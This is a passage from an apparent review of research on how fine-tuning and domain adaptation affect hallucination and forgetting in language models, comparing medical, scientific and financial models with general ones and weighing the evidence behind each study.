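*Early stopping* means ending training when accuracy on held-out questions stops rising, and *filtering* means removing the Unknown examples before training. Gekhman and colleagues compared training sets drawn from a single category, and their results show what each remedy can do. The "natural mixture" has the four categories in their original proportions.

| Training set | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts, 50 epochs |
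|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

With early stopping, the model trained only on Unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly. After 50 epochs it answered 55.8% correctly, so it had lost access to many facts it previously always got right.

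Filtering can also be too strict. The model trained only on HighlyKnown facts did worse than the one trained on MaybeKnown facts, mainly because it answered fewer MaybeKnown test questions correctly (60% compared with 70%). Training on MaybeKnown facts seems to help a model retrieve other facts that it knows imperfectly.

Early stopping and filtering protect a model's existing knowledge during fine-tuning for a task or a style, but they don't help to add knowledge, such as a hospital's own drug list. Early stopping works because training ends before the model has learned most of the new facts, and filtering removes those facts from the training data.

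Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled and early stopping, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all test questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training for 50 epochs no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

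### Overconfidence and the loss of old facts

Real training data makes it hard to know exactly what a model has seen. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models, usually with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject, an employer and a home city. The biographies worded these facts in many ways, and the researchers tested recall of each person's facts with sentence patterns the model had not seen for that person.

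The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how many people came from Shanghai. Their performance then stopped improving, at the level of an ideal model that knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. The models began to link individual names to facts only after the plateau.

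As soon as the models learned about individual people, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. For an unknown person, a model should give each city a probability of 1%, which produces a loss of 4.6. If it gives 90% to one wrong city and divides the rest equally, the right city gets about 0.1% and the loss rises to 6.9. Its predictions for unknown people are then worse than they were before it learned about anyone. The models' confidence about unknown people was still lower on average than their confidence about people in the training data, so some signal of unfamiliarity remained.

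Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Recall of the old people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the models had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such loss, so further training alone was not the cause.

*Replay* mixes old training data with the new. It reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the models recover what they had lost, but it did not prevent the initial collapse.

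Most of the harm in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments came at the beginning of training, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found most of it at the end. One possible reason is that Gekhman and colleagues' model, PaLM 2-S, had to learn a new question format and was trained partly on known facts, so its accuracy rose at first. Zucchet and colleagues' models had already learned the format and, without replay, were trained only on facts about new people. Early stopping may therefore offer little protection when a training set contains nothing familiar.

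### Why new facts damage old ones

One explanation for hallucination is Kang and colleagues' "blind guess", in which training a model on answers outside its existing knowledge teaches it to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. Other experiments suggest that new facts also interfere directly with how a model stores or retrieves old ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, separated types of knowledge that earlier studies had mixed. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then used half of those 2,000 for fine-tuning and half for testing, and kept the remaining 1,000 as new knowledge.

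When every fine-tuning fact of one type, such as birth year, was new to the model, accuracy on that type of fact about familiar people fell by more than half, from 44–65% to 18–32% across the four types. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only a few points, probably because the training set still contained familiar examples of them.

The share of new facts within a type, such as birth years, mattered more than their share of the whole training set. A small number of new birth years did much more harm when the set contained no familiar ones. Some of this difference could come from having fewer birth-year examples, but accuracy also fell further on real questions from Wikidata. A company would risk this greater harm if it fine-tuned a model on a kind of fact the model had never seen, such as internal product codes.

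Dang and colleagues also examined *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. After training on new facts, the models gave less weight to the person's name in the question and relatively more to the surrounding words. The harm spread most to questions worded like the training questions. In one experiment, accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

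Ending the training with familiar facts largely repaired the damage. When these facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people approached that of a model trained only on familiar facts. The same data worked less well in random order.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the loss of knowledge during fine-tuning to the *feed-forward layers*, which process each token's internal representation separately and appear to store many factual associations. Attention patterns in their models stayed stable during fine-tuning, and a tiny network without attention reproduced the main effects.

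Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this disagreement in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the 2024 experiment with newer Qwen and Llama models, training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts while allowing only some of the weights to change. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. "Old facts" are those that the model had answered consistently before fine-tuning and that were not in the training set.

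| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 96% |

Changing the feed-forward layers was enough to cause the full loss. The shift in attention that Dang and colleagues observed could be a consequence of this change, because attention depends on representations that the feed-forward layers help produce.

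Kaplan and colleagues next varied how closely new names resembled old ones. They taught a model new facts, each placing an invented location in a real country. Some locations had plausible names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million new facts with plausible names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by no more than 4 points, although the model had learned just as many facts.

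Their explanation treats each name as a vector k, the model's internal representation of it. Learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer for an old name by approximately

change in score = learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_old)

The answer term depends on how the possible answer relates to the new fact's answer. The last factor is large when the two names have similar representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning that a random identifier is in Greece hardly affects it.

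This counts against the idea that the model runs out of capacity, since the number of facts was the same. It is weaker evidence against blind guessing, because a model could learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treat identifiers differently. If interference is the explanation, specialised vocabularies may be especially prone to it. For example, many drug names share endings, and a new one may closely resemble several that the model has already learned, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test drug names.

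They did find a way to add facts with much less damage. *Self-distillation* adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · divergence from the earlier copy

With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes in the weights themselves was much less effective.

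Avoiding supervised fine-tuning doesn't remove the risk, because continued pretraining can cause the same interference. Dang and colleagues turned their questions and answers into plain text and trained on that. In the original set-up, replacing the familiar birth years with new ones lowered accuracy on birth years from 66% to 56%. With smaller batches, and therefore many more updates to the weights, it lowered accuracy from 42% to 2%. This text was much less varied than a real medical corpus, so the size of the effect may be different there.

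### Replay, gradual learning and earlier mixing

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. It can affect general skills as well as facts. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoid it by keeping the original model and placing the fine-tuned model's answer in the original model's prompt. Across 11 benchmarks, the original model stayed within 2.2 points of its usual general performance on average and gained most of the specialised ability. This requires running two models for every request.

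Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, combined replay with choosing training facts gradually. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on MaybeKnown questions, then re-sorted all the questions. Of the roughly 98,000 questions that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown, about 10,400 had moved into a better category, although the model had not trained on them. They suggest that learning one fact helps a model retrieve related ones. However, chance explains a good part of the movement, since about 5,300 questions also moved into a better category when the original model was retested without training.

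The second stage of training used the questions that were now MaybeKnown, plus a sample of HighlyKnown ones equal to 20%. The number of HighlyKnown questions grew by 15,500 in the first stage and by another 3,700 in the second. On separate test questions, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 33.8%, and a third stage brought no further gain. Without the HighlyKnown sample, the second stage reached 33.6%, so replaying those questions contributed little to overall accuracy.

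Developers can also introduce specialised text during pretraining. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, the data company DatologyAI (2026) mixed a small collection of domain text into the pretraining data, repeated it many times, and then fine-tuned on the same collection. In tests on chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, this produced a lower loss on new text from the domain and less forgetting of general text than fine-tuning alone. Adding general data during later training did not close the gap.

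Domain loss improved by between 0.8% and 2.0%, with the smallest improvement for chemistry, which most resembled the general corpus. An organisation that starts from a finished model can't use this method without paying for pretraining. DatologyAI estimates that a small model trained this way becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned model three times its size only after processing about a trillion tokens in use.

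*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) studied a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models read a mixture of general and specialised text. The mixtures beat specialised text alone on code and mathematics, and the models forgot less of what they had learned from general text. But training on the mixtures also began much earlier than training on specialised text alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping general text. A mixture of general knowledge and dialogue barely changed the loss on science questions (1.856 with it, 1.858 without).

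### Learning a field's style before its facts

A model can sound like a specialist before it has learned much about the field. Doll and colleagues followed eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, through continued pretraining on the German medical corpus. At 18 points, they merged the weights with those of the original chat model to preserve its ability to follow instructions, then tested the result. They used multiple-choice questions to measure medical knowledge and had GPT-5-mini compare the adapted model's answers to open questions with those of the original.

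The judge's preference for the adapted models reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while knowledge took 3.5 billion. The researchers fitted curves of the form

gain after t tokens = G · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where G is the eventual gain and τ sets the speed. A curve that reaches 90% at 3.5 billion tokens has reached only about 67% at 1.7 billion. A developer who relied on the judge could therefore stop when a third of the achievable gain in knowledge was still missing.

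In the judge's separate scores, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early in training, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. A comparison without a judge also showed that the models' word choices changed mostly at the beginning.

The difference in speed is only a tendency, seen in five of the six models for which both curves could be fitted reliably (p = 0.06). Results were also less encouraging than the preference scores on a harder test, which used health conversations graded by criteria written by doctors. Only two of the eight adapted models finished with higher scores than the originals.

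### From short questions to summaries

Gekhman and colleagues warned that their remedies still needed testing on longer text. Becker and colleagues tested them on longer answers written from memory. They split the responses in a fine-tuning set into claims and had a stronger model write five factual questions about each claim. The pretrained model answered each question twice. The researchers kept a claim if at least two questions drew a correct answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. On this test, the model already knew 79% of the claims.

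The researchers then varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training set fixed. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote biographies of 500 real people. Software checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | People the model declined to describe | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
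|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 40% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39% |

Raising the share of known claims in the training set from 50% to 100% cut unsupported claims from about 6,500 to 2,500, but it also removed more than a third of the supported ones. Gekhman and colleagues found a linear trend, whereas here training sets with 50% and 0% known claims gave almost the same accuracy. Much of the improvement came from refusals. In the training set with only known claims, refusals occurred only where the model lacked knowledge, so the model may have learned when to abstain.

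Kaplan and colleagues tested training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples covering varied requests. Accuracy on facts outside the training set fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning and by 1.7 with self-distillation. The training was realistic, but the test again used short factual questions.

Summarisation differs because the document supplies the facts. A model fine-tuned on hospital notes paired with faithful summaries doesn't need to have learned a patient's dose beforehand, because it can reduce its loss by copying the dose from the note. For this reason, Becker and colleagues don't apply their filter to claims already present in the prompt. A training summary with unsupported details, as in the BBC dataset, is closer to an Unknown example. Becker and colleagues cite work by Thulke and others in which removing unfaithful training examples made retrieval-augmented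 generation more faithful.

Filtering out unknown facts could even make summaries worse. Goyal and colleagues (2024), as described in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), studied models fine-tuned to answer from a supplied text. When a model already knew many of the training answers, it could answer without reading the text and came to rely more on memory. Adding examples in which the text contradicted its memory made the model rely more on the text.

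## Whether domain-adapted models hallucinate less

In published comparisons, domain-adapted models mostly haven't hallucinated less than general ones. Models tuned on scientific papers did slightly worse than the general models they came from, and a small model tuned on financial text invented figures in most of its summaries. The main exception is MedGemma, a medical model, which hallucinated less than the general model that Google built it from. Most organisations that want a specialised model choose a finished one, such as MedGemma or SciTulu (for research papers), instead of training their own, and they expect it to make fewer false statements about its field than a general model would.

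Whether a domain-adapted model appears to hallucinate less depends largely on which general model it is compared with. A medical model may do worse than the best general models of its day and still do better than its *starting model*, the general model that its developers trained further. Only a comparison with the starting model can show what the specialised training did.

### Medical models against newer general ones

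*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) cites a comparison of seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks. The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The tasks included spotting nonsensical exam questions, recognising that none of the offered answers was right, and giving the title of a paper from its PubMed number. The test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings with a medical model.

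The citation gets one detail wrong, giving the p-value as below 0.001 when the original was 0.012. The original value is still fairly strong evidence that the two groups differed. A p-value below 0.001 isn't possible when comparing groups of seven and four models, because an exact test would give 0.006 even if every general model had beaten every medical one.

The difference in hallucination rates between the medical and general models is weak evidence that medical training caused it. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA and two Alpaca-based models, all built on Meta's first LLaMA, from early 2023. The general group included much newer models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave hallucination-free responses 87.6% of the time, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. The gap therefore reflects about two years of general progress as well as any effect of medical training. Physicians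 who examined the remaining errors traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. If that is typical, more medical text would help less than better reasoning.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* suggests another explanation for the gap, that training on narrow clinical text gives a model strong priors and makes it worse at estimating its own uncertainty. This is plausible, but the age of the models could also explain the gap.

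A second set of figures, from *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), has the same problem. Four small models each answered about 21,000 medical questions, and the paper apparently counted wrong answers as hallucinations.

| Model | Starting model | Hallucination rate, by question |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | LLaMA | 57.3% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 44.6% |
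| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 | 20.8% |

The rate falls with each row, from the oldest starting model to the newest. The general model has the lowest rate, but it also has the newest starting model, so isolating the effect of medical training would require giving the same questions to LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral. The rates also depend heavily on the mix of questions. On about 5,000 automatically generated questions about research papers, all four models had rates below 8%.

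General models also do better on some tests of detecting hallucinations. *MedHallu* (2025) found that they could outperform medically fine-tuned models at recognising false medical answers when the prompt supplied relevant knowledge.

### MedGemma and Gemma 3

Comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 avoids the problem of differences in model age, because MedGemma is Gemma 3 with further medical training. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3, on 131 prompts that had led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hallucinate. A detector made of several language models checked the responses for seven kinds of error: false medical facts, bad citations, faulty reasoning, distorted context, unsafe advice, ignored instructions and other inaccuracies.

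MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 on all seven. It still hallucinated in 65.1% of its responses, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3 32B and 80.2% for QwQ 32B, two general models of similar size. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected prompts that had already caused trouble.

The advantage does not extend clearly to medical models as a group. MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1, the other medical model in the test, averaged a rate of 64%, while the general models averaged 67%. With 131 prompts, the margin of error for a single model is about eight points, so the three-point gap could easily be chance. The test also did not include HuatuoGPT-o1's starting model.

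The detector was right about 82% of the time on a balanced set of 260 examples, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the sound answers. Pan and colleagues corrected the overall rates for such mistakes, but their correction assumes that the detector errs equally often on every model's answers. If it is less likely to flag clinical phrasing, part of MedGemma's advantage could come from the model's style.

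Medical training also left at least one weakness in place. MedGemma's and Gemma 3's scores on medical exam questions both fell by more than 35% when Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct, rather than that only one was.

### Knowledge and answer quality in German medical models

Doll and colleagues did not count hallucinations in the German medical models they trained, but these models show more about style because each can be compared with its own starting model. A language-model judge came to prefer most of the adapted models before their medical knowledge had caught up. Only two of the eight scored higher than their starting models on 180 health conversations graded against doctors' criteria.

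The judge's preference scores typically levelled off between 0.61 and 0.70 for the Qwen2.5 models and between 0.53 and 0.64 for the newer Qwen3 models, where 0.5 means no preference. The largest Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, then declined and finished slightly below its starting model.

Scores on the doctors' criteria followed knowledge more closely. The two models that improved, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, were the two with the clearest gains in knowledge. The Qwen2.5 model improved from about 0.155 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect score. The three other Qwen3 models scored below their starting models. A hospital that relied on the judge's preferences could therefore have adopted a model that had become worse by the doctors' criteria.

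The health conversations are a rough measure. Software had translated 151 of the 180 into German, and Doll and colleagues warn that scores from so few conversations may be noisy. They also note that they did not train the models further in following instructions. Such training normally reinforces the careful answers that the criteria reward, so some of the lower scores may reflect its absence rather than a loss of medical knowledge. The adapted models showed no catastrophic forgetting on general tests.

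Doll and colleagues also compared the adapted models with larger general ones. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a preference score of 0.26 against the 14-billion-parameter version before adaptation and 0.46 afterwards, so medical training nearly made up for having half the parameters. An organisation with enough hardware could have used the larger model without medical training and got answers that the judge rated at least as good.

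### Scientific models and the models they came from

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared more pairs of models in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* Their test, SciFactCheck, has 2,500 prompts, each about one scientific concept. The concepts are divided equally among five fields: engineering; life sciences; physical sciences and mathematics; social and behavioural sciences; and arts and humanities. Most come from survey papers with more than 100 citations, but those for arts and humanities come from the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. For each concept, a model writes a 200-word paragraph without a source document, then lists references for it.

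The researchers tested 18 models. Seven were scientific models from four families: SciLitLLM, built on Qwen2.5; S1-Base, built on Qwen3; SciTulu, built on Tulu 2, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2; and OpenScholar, built on Llama 3.1 and designed to work with retrieved papers. Nine were open general models, and the other two, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar, were commercial models included for reference.

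Software calculated five scores for each response:

- *survey support*, the share of atomic claims that the survey paper supports, reduced if the response is short (this is OpenFActScore with a different reference text)
- *web support*, which combines the share of claims that Google results support with the number of supported claims
- *assertiveness*, a rating of how certain the wording sounds, from 1 to 6
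- *internal confidence*, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote
- a *citation score*, which combines the share of references that exist with the number of real references

The table gives the median for each group. The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and it is positive where general models scored higher.

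| Score | General models | Scientific models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey support | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Web support | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Assertiveness | 4.837 | 4.869 | −0.15 |
| Internal confidence | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |
| Citation score | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |

The scientific models' claims had less support, and their responses contained fewer valid references. Their responses also sounded slightly more certain, although the models assigned lower probabilities to the words they generated. All five differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 2,500 responses per model, even a tiny difference would be significant.

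The effects are small. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect size of 0.15 would mean that a randomly chosen response from a general model outscored one from a scientific model 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For internal confidence, which showed the largest effect, the figure would be 60%.

The citation scores are low for both groups. If a response lists n references, of which v exist, the score is

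citation score = 2PR / (P + R), with P = v/n and R = min(v/5, 1)

where 5 is the median number of references across all models. A score of 0.182, the general models' median, is what a response earns for one real reference out of six. The scientific models' median of zero means that, in at least half of their responses, the software could not confirm a single reference.

### Differences between the pairs

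The group medians include Llama 2 models that were not the direct starting point for any scientific model, so the individual pairs are more informative. Each cell shows the starting model's average score, followed by the scientific model's.

| Scientific model | Survey support | Citation score | Assertiveness | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 4.765 → 4.821 | −0.166 → −0.228 |
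| SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 4.793 → 4.802 | −0.205 → −0.169 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 4.787 → 4.793 | −0.360 → −0.374 |
| SciLitLLM 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 4.782 → 4.747 | −0.116 → −0.173 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 4.807 → 4.791 | −0.114 → −0.105 |
| S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 4.850 → 4.912 | −0.097 → −0.141 |
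| S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 4.833 → 4.853 | −0.149 → −0.108 |

The citation score fell in all seven pairs. Survey support fell by five to seven points in the four models built on Qwen and by two points in OpenScholar, but it hardly changed in either SciTulu model. So the harm to factual claims may depend on how each team trained its models.

OpenScholar also improved on one measure, web support, scoring 0.629 compared with 0.604 for Llama 3.1. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think retrieval is the likely reason. If so, the gain is weak evidence about whether training on scientific text reduces hallucination.

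Only three of the seven pairs show both more assertive wording and lower internal confidence: SciTulu 7B, OpenScholar and S1-Base 8B. Internal confidence fell in the four smaller pairs, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and rose in the three larger ones. Both SciLitLLM models became less assertive. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. This would fit the early change of style in Doll and colleagues' models, but the seven pairs support it only for some small models. No model's assertiveness changed by more than 0.07 on the six-point scale.

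Internal confidence is also an indirect measure of knowledge, because a model that has learned a fact but could word it in ten equally good ways will give each wording a low probability. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully validated either measure as a test for overclaiming. They found almost no correlation between assertive wording and the other scores, so a confident tone was a poor indicator of accuracy in these models.

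### How far human judges agreed with the scores

The human checks support the citation result more than the other results. One annotator examined 115 references from SciTulu 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the software had correctly classified 90% of them as existing or not. The check covers only existence. Of the 35 real references, 10 had nothing to do with the concept, and all 10 were in arts and humanities.

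Two people in each field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, judged 958 factual claims made by GPT-4o mini and Sonar. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.30. It was highest in the life sciences (0.57) and close to zero in arts and humanities (0.06). They also often disagreed about which statements were scientific claims that needed checking.

Agreement between the judges and the software was 0.27 for web support and 0.05 for survey support. The 0.27 may be too high, because the judges mainly used the same web extracts as the software. The 0.05 is barely better than chance. A survey paper can't include every true statement about its subject, so software that relies on one will reject many correct claims.

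Such noise alone does not explain why the scientific models scored lower, since mistakes that are equally common in both groups usually shrink the difference between them, as in the FaithJudge example. The software could create a false difference only if its error rates differed between the groups, for instance if it rejected true claims more often when they were detailed or technical. Nobody has tested this, and the human judges did not assess any scientific model's claims. The survey scores are therefore reasonable evidence that these models did not become much more accurate, but weaker evidence that they became less accurate.

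The comparison was likely biased in favour of the scientific models, because their training data was more likely to include the survey papers that the software used as a reference. Even so, their survey scores were no better.

### A summariser that learned to invent figures

In the comparisons so far, models mainly answered questions or wrote from memory. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* tested summaries of supplied documents and found far more damage from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, an open general model from 2023, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks. The original and tuned models then each summarised 160 synthetic financial passages and 80 excerpts from American companies' annual reports.

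A program flagged any summary containing an amount of money it could not find in the source. It flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries and 82.5% of the tuned model's.

One excerpt reported that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no monetary amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The tuned model wrote that the company had revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million, and added a fall in operating income.

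The tuned model inserted some of these invented figures regardless of the input. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries, "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% and "USD 1033 million" in 28%. None of these phrases appeared in the original model's summaries. The tuned model seems to have learned what a financial summary usually contains and filled in the figures from memory, much like the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues found in answers to unfamiliar questions.

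The tuned model improved at other tasks. On a five-point automatic scale, its score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Each task had only ten test items, but the results illustrate how a developer who checked only the format of the lists could miss the problem with the summaries.

### The effect of more training data

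The researchers also trained a version on 3,500 examples that added financial questions and calculations to the writing tasks. The program flagged this version's summaries more often, although people commonly assume that practice with numbers reduces numerical errors. Because this version had also received more training, the researchers trained a control on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone.

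| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Summaries flagged for invented amounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4% |
| Financial writing | 1,000 | 82.5% |
| Financial writing | 3,500 | 64.6% |
| Financial writing, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% |

Training on more of the same data did not raise the rate, so the amount of training alone doesn't explain the 90.8%. But the control's rate of 64.6% isn't evidence that more data made the model more faithful, because on synthetic passages the control often repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented figures.

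Poor arithmetic is not the main cause either. A separate version trained only on calculations got within 1% of the right answer on 32% of financial problems. The original model got that close on none of them, yet it wrote much more faithful summaries.

### Weaknesses of the financial study

The detector sometimes flagged amounts that were in the source but in a different format. This happened mostly with real annual reports, where it flagged 35% of the original model's summaries. The researchers concluded that these flags were false alarms. The fairest test uses the 120 texts that contained no amounts of money, because if a summary of one of those texts includes an amount, the model must have added it.

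| Model | Source has no amounts of money | Source has amounts of money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 writing examples | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| 3,500 mixed examples | 90.0% | 91.7% |

On texts without amounts, the original model had one flagged summary out of 120, and the model trained on 1,000 examples had 116. No plausible detector error could explain that difference. The claim that practice with calculations increased hallucination is less certain. The model with that practice did slightly better than the one without it on texts without amounts, and its higher overall rate comes entirely from texts where the detector is less reliable.

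The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives 98% for the model trained on mixed examples, but the tables give 90.8%. The original model's overall rate is 5.4% in one table and 5.8% in another, while the results for the separate groups of texts imply 6.3%. These discrepancies are much too small to change the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

More importantly, the study used only one small model and one narrow set of synthetic examples. If most of those examples ended in a summary with revenue and cash flow, the model could lower its loss by always including those figures. The study did not test training summaries that left out figures missing from the source, or equally repetitive examples from another field. It shows that about 1,000 examples can make a faithful summariser unfaithful, but not that financial text itself has this effect.

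### Other explanations for the differences

The same uncertainty affects the other comparisons, because none includes a control model given the same amount of further training on general text. Any further training can disturb what a model has already learned, so a loss after training on scientific papers may have little to do with their scientific content. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific models' developers used different methods, texts and mixtures of data, and that their own test can't separate the effects of these factors.

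Domain adaptation could also lower a model's score by making it worse at following instructions, without any loss of knowledge. SciFactCheck requires a paragraph of a set length and references in a standard format. Suppose a general model lists five references, two of them real, and its scientific version lists only two, one of them real. The scientific version has invented a smaller share of its references (50% versus 60%) but has a lower citation score (0.29 versus 0.40). References in the wrong format could lower its score further, since the software made errors in parsing 13% of the references that the annotator checked. A fair comparison would report how many references each model invented as well as the combined score.

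Data quality may explain why MedGemma improved and the financial summariser collapsed. Google had far more resources than a team with 1,000 synthetic examples, and it could test many versions before releasing one. But no study has compared versions of Gemma 3 trained on medical data of different quality to measure the effect. MedGemma's improvement was also measured on medical questions, so it is not evidence that the model writes more faithful summaries.

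No study here compares a leading model of late 2026 with a specialised version of itself. The newest general models in any of the comparisons are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which these three outperformed two specialised tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on medical benchmarks. A hospital choosing between such products can use that result, but it does not show how medical training changed the models inside the two tools, because the study did not test them against their starting models.

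## Ways to adapt a model and keep it faithful to its sources

After choosing a model, an organisation can change what goes into the prompt, train the model further, or check its output. Most of these methods have improved some measure of accuracy or faithfulness, but the improvement can be misleading because a model can also score well by copying its source or saying very little.

### Examples and repeated sentences in the prompt

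The easiest way to adapt a model is to put a few documents and their summaries in the prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. *AdaptEval* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on scientific and medical papers, using each paper's abstract as the reference summary. With no examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a ROUGE score of 10.9 on medical papers, compared with 24.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. With two examples, the smaller model's score rose to 21.1 and the larger model's fell to 22.4.

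Fine-tuning the small model raised its ROUGE score further, to about 26. But when two experts ranked summaries of 25 scientific papers by how well their vocabulary and style suited the field, they mostly preferred the ones written with two examples in the prompt. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.4. The results show that examples can teach a model the form of a summary, but Afzal and colleagues did not measure whether examples also make summaries more faithful.

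Jaaouine and King asked six models to summarise the eight yeast abstracts, and in some prompts they repeated one or two sentences from the abstract. These sentences were either the closest in meaning to "result", "method" and "conclusion" or chosen at random. The table gives the average of six measures of similarity between the summary and the abstract.

| Prompt | Average similarity to the abstract |
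|---|---|
| "Summarise:" and the abstract | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Request for a concise abstract with five named sections | 0.576 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repeating random sentences worked better than repeating key ones, which counts against the idea that repetition helps by drawing attention to the main points. A summary that copied the whole abstract would score close to 1, so the models may simply have copied more. The request for a concise abstract may have scored lowest because a shorter summary shares fewer words with its source. Nobody checked the summaries for errors, so the experiment can't show whether repetition reduces hallucination.

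### Retrieval in legal research

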